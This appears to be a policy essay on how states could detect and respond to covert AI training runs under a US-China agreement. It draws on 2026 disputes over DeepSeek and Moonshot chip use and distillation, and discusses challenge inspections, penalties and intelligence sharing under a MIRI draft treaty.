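American officials have already made public accusations about Chinese AI training. These disputes show how officials handle evidence about training and how Beijing responds, although they are not treaty cases. The accusations concern American export controls on chips, which China never accepted, and distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers), which no treaty forbids.

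In February 2026 an unnamed senior official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which may have violated US export controls. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official thought the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used them. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia* adds that the official expected DeepSeek to attribute the training to chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer.

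Deccan Herald reported that the official declined to explain how the government knew. That may have protected a source, but it made the charge very hard to test. If outsiders found no sign of Nvidia chips, that would be consistent with both the official's prediction and DeepSeek's innocence.

In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups, most of them Chinese, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the charge could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing. In a memo, Kratsios told agencies to share intelligence with American developers and help them defend themselves, but The Next Web found no sanctions in it.

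News emerged in June that the administration had also been withholding a penalty. A committee of several agencies had agreed in 2025 to put DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that the administration had not listed them because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing. The motive was similar to the one behind American policy toward Pakistan in the 1980s, but officials were now making the accusation openly and withholding only the penalty.

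On July 16 another Chinese company, Moonshot, released its Kimi K3 model. Six days later Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model of the American company Anthropic (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The White House also alleged improper use of Nvidia chips and threatened sanctions (Semafor 2026, *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*).

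The training was over by then. Quartz (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to publish the model's full weights, the files that make up a trained model, on July 27. Once other people had downloaded them, no penalty could have got the copies back.

Beijing replied on the day Moonshot had set for publication. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese ministry said that the American accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and applied a double standard, because American companies had distilled Chinese models too. Russia had responded similarly to the charges about its 9M729 missile, demanding proof and making accusations of its own. But the ministry also asked for more dialogue on AI, so the public quarrel had not closed off diplomacy.

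Penalties followed. In July, Leo Schwartz of The Information reported that the Commerce Department had begun a formal investigation of Chinese companies' access to American chips. In October, the U.S. government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

In November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through other countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the rule requires licenses for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. China threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

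The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the Chinese companies, who said that the developer Z.AI had fallen behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

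On this evidence, technical barriers have slowed Chinese developers, and a chip shortage may slow them further. Neither requires Beijing to confess or other governments to believe an accusation. But it would be harder to slow a state with a large hidden stock of its own chips, which a treaty violator would probably have.

### When companies hold the evidence

Companies can often detect distillation before any intelligence agency can. Just Security describes campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts to extract answers from American models. A company could find evidence of such campaigns in its own customer records. Under a treaty, a cloud provider might notice that several small customers were running parts of one large job, or a chipmaker might notice a missing shipment.

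Such records could support a public charge without exposing a spy or a hacked network, so they are more like the durable source in the table. But the companies have their own interests. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and Nvidia sells the chips in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). A doubtful ally would want to see the records themselves, which may contain trade secrets and customers' data.

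Companies also make it harder for a government to keep a suspected violation quiet. A government can order its intelligence officers to say nothing, but a company that believes a rival has cheated can publish the evidence unless the law forbids it. But a company that profits from the suspected customer may never report the violation.

### Complaining in private, with a deadline

A private complaint lets the suspected government stop the run without confessing. The government may not have known about the run if a company or military unit kept it secret. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a government that discovers a forbidden run must halt it and report it to the agreement's technical body. A government that was warned privately could do this and present the run as its own discovery.

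Scher and colleagues set short deadlines for complaints. Under Article XI, a government with a concern notifies the suspected state, the head of the technical body and an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modeled the procedure, allows ten days. If the explanation is inadequate, the accuser can request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, called a challenge inspection. Once the council approves, the state must open the site within 24 hours.

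Even if the council voted immediately, this would take about six days, which is fast enough for the run in the example because it has two weeks left. But in six days a site with 10,000 H100 chips could finish two runs at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, a site with 100,000 chips would complete only about 2% of a run in six days. Scher and colleagues say that even their five-day deadline may need to be shorter. Raising the training limit would do more to give diplomats time, but it would also allow the more powerful models that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

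The main objection to a private complaint is that a guilty state would use the time to hide evidence, as Soviet germ weapons scientists did before the visits of 1991. An AI developer could copy a model and delete its logs within hours. The draft lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before an inspection, but the developer could still send the model out over a cable. The chips are much harder to move, so inspectors might find a forbidden data center without being able to prove what had been trained there.

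Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that an agreement needs monitoring during training and a fast way to challenge suspicious activity. He considers a US-China agreement that would require both countries to declare large training runs in advance and let others monitor those runs. If the agreement caught a forbidden run only after someone had trained and copied the model, he writes, it would provide "information, not a warning".

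Daley is right about the timing, but a hidden site would have no monitoring equipment. A complaint about such a site would have to come early, while the suspected state was collecting chips or connecting the power.

### Penalties agreed in advance

A deadline puts little pressure on the suspected state unless it expects consequences for missing it. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the penalties will be. His examples of penalties are modest: tougher inspections, or suspending access to each other's markets. Agreeing beforehand would save the weeks that governments might otherwise spend arguing over a response while the run continued.

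The Pakistan case suggests keeping the early penalties small, so that officials have less reason to avoid concluding that a violation occurred. A government that was 60% confident of a violation would find it easier to ask for extra inspections than to end its trade with China.

The penalties in the MIRI draft go much further. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Taking hardware makes more sense than ordering a state to delete a model, because inspectors can count chips but not secret copies of a file. The council can also recommend "Protective Actions", which Article XII defines to include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers.

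Article XII makes these actions a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A training run with days left is almost always time-sensitive, so the exception could cover most of the cases that matter. The article requires "credible evidence" but doesn't specify a probability. If states attacked at 60% confidence, four attacks in ten would hit a state that had not committed the suspected violation.

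A state that takes such action must also publish a statement naming its targets and their role, as soon as security permits, so a complaint first raised in private could lead to a public accusation. Under the draft, the parties promise not to retaliate against justified actions, but a nuclear power whose data center had just been bombed might not feel bound by it.

According to an essay criticizing *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's Plan A describes in detail how the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI computing power, while losing their own, but gives little detail on how they would settle a disagreement before then. In the scenario, a dispute over a new training method ends with the two presidents bargaining and shouting at each other. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and doubts that any fixed procedure would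 suit both countries.

One of the plan's writers replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The writer thought that even an agreement that left countries to "muddle through" case by case would be better than none. That may be true for disputes over research policy, which can take months, but it is less convincing for a suspected covert run, because two governments that disagreed about intercepted logs would have to invent a procedure and use it within days.

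### Who could receive the intelligence?

An international body that kept secrets could give the detecting state another option. Carnegie and Carson found that the International Atomic Energy Agency received more intelligence once it became better at protecting what it was given. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's experience and propose an "Information Consolidation" division to collect reports from governments and whistleblowers. Its staff would have to convince intelligence services that sharing carried little risk.

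But the same article requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. The rule is meant to help both countries check compliance for themselves. It would also pass an American report about a Chinese data center to Chinese officials, and vice versa. The division might therefore work well for suspicions about a third country. If the suspect were the United States or China, the two countries most able to carry out a large covert run, it would protect a source no better than a private complaint would.

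Challenge inspections under the AI agreement need the consensus of its Executive Council, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. A similar rule would strengthen the AI agreement, though it might make the two countries less willing to sign.

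The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Limits like this are largely political. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. A government with only a few inspections left might hesitate to use one on a suspicion that was 60% likely to be right.

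Daley suggests that a panel of experts whom both sides trust or have cleared to see secrets should test whether an agreement's monitoring system can catch cheaters. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions with their range of uncertainty. Governments could adapt the idea to judge particular accusations. If a panel reported that a forbidden run was 50% to 70% likely, other governments would learn how strong the evidence was without seeing the hacked logs.

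It is unclear who would trust such a panel. If it included American and Chinese members, each government would fear that the other's experts would report back what they saw. If it excluded them, neither government would be likely to share its best intelligence, and smaller states might still suspect that the great powers chose what the panel saw. A panel would probably receive satellite pictures, chip records and company data more often than logs from a live network intrusion, so it would be most useful when the evidence was fairly durable.

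An inspector looking for a forbidden run may also learn how a company trains its models or how much computing power a military has, so Daley expects governments to restrict access. The restrictions would leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement could use to demand more intrusive checks. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reveals whether a run is legal and as little else as possible, but concedes that no one has shown such equipment would work against a hostile state.

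### Saying nothing

Silence makes the most sense when the run is finished or nearly finished. The detecting state can no longer prevent the model from being built, but through its network access it may learn what the model can do, who is using it and whether a larger run is coming. It would lose this source of information by making an accusation. If other states would respond with runs of their own, the case also meets both of Carnegie and Carson's conditions for hiding a violation.

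In the meantime, the detecting state can strengthen its computer defenses, watch the suspected site more closely and make it harder for the other side to get chips. American companies' safeguards against distillation were a measure of this kind, and they seem to have slowed at least one Chinese developer. The detecting state can also look for evidence that it could reveal later without losing its access.

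However, silence leaves everyone else unprotected. If advanced AI threatens human survival, as MIRI believes, a government that hid a dangerous run to protect an intelligence source would risk far more than it saved. Someone who expects the model to be only modestly better than existing ones could reasonably choose to protect the source.

Silence may also fail to prevent a race. The state that detects the violation is the first with a reason to respond in kind. Its leaders might decide they need a secret training run of their own, and the officials who kept the first violation quiet would then have a second one to hide. If an engineer or a company later revealed both, other countries would learn that the two strongest members had been cheating and that at least one had known about the other.
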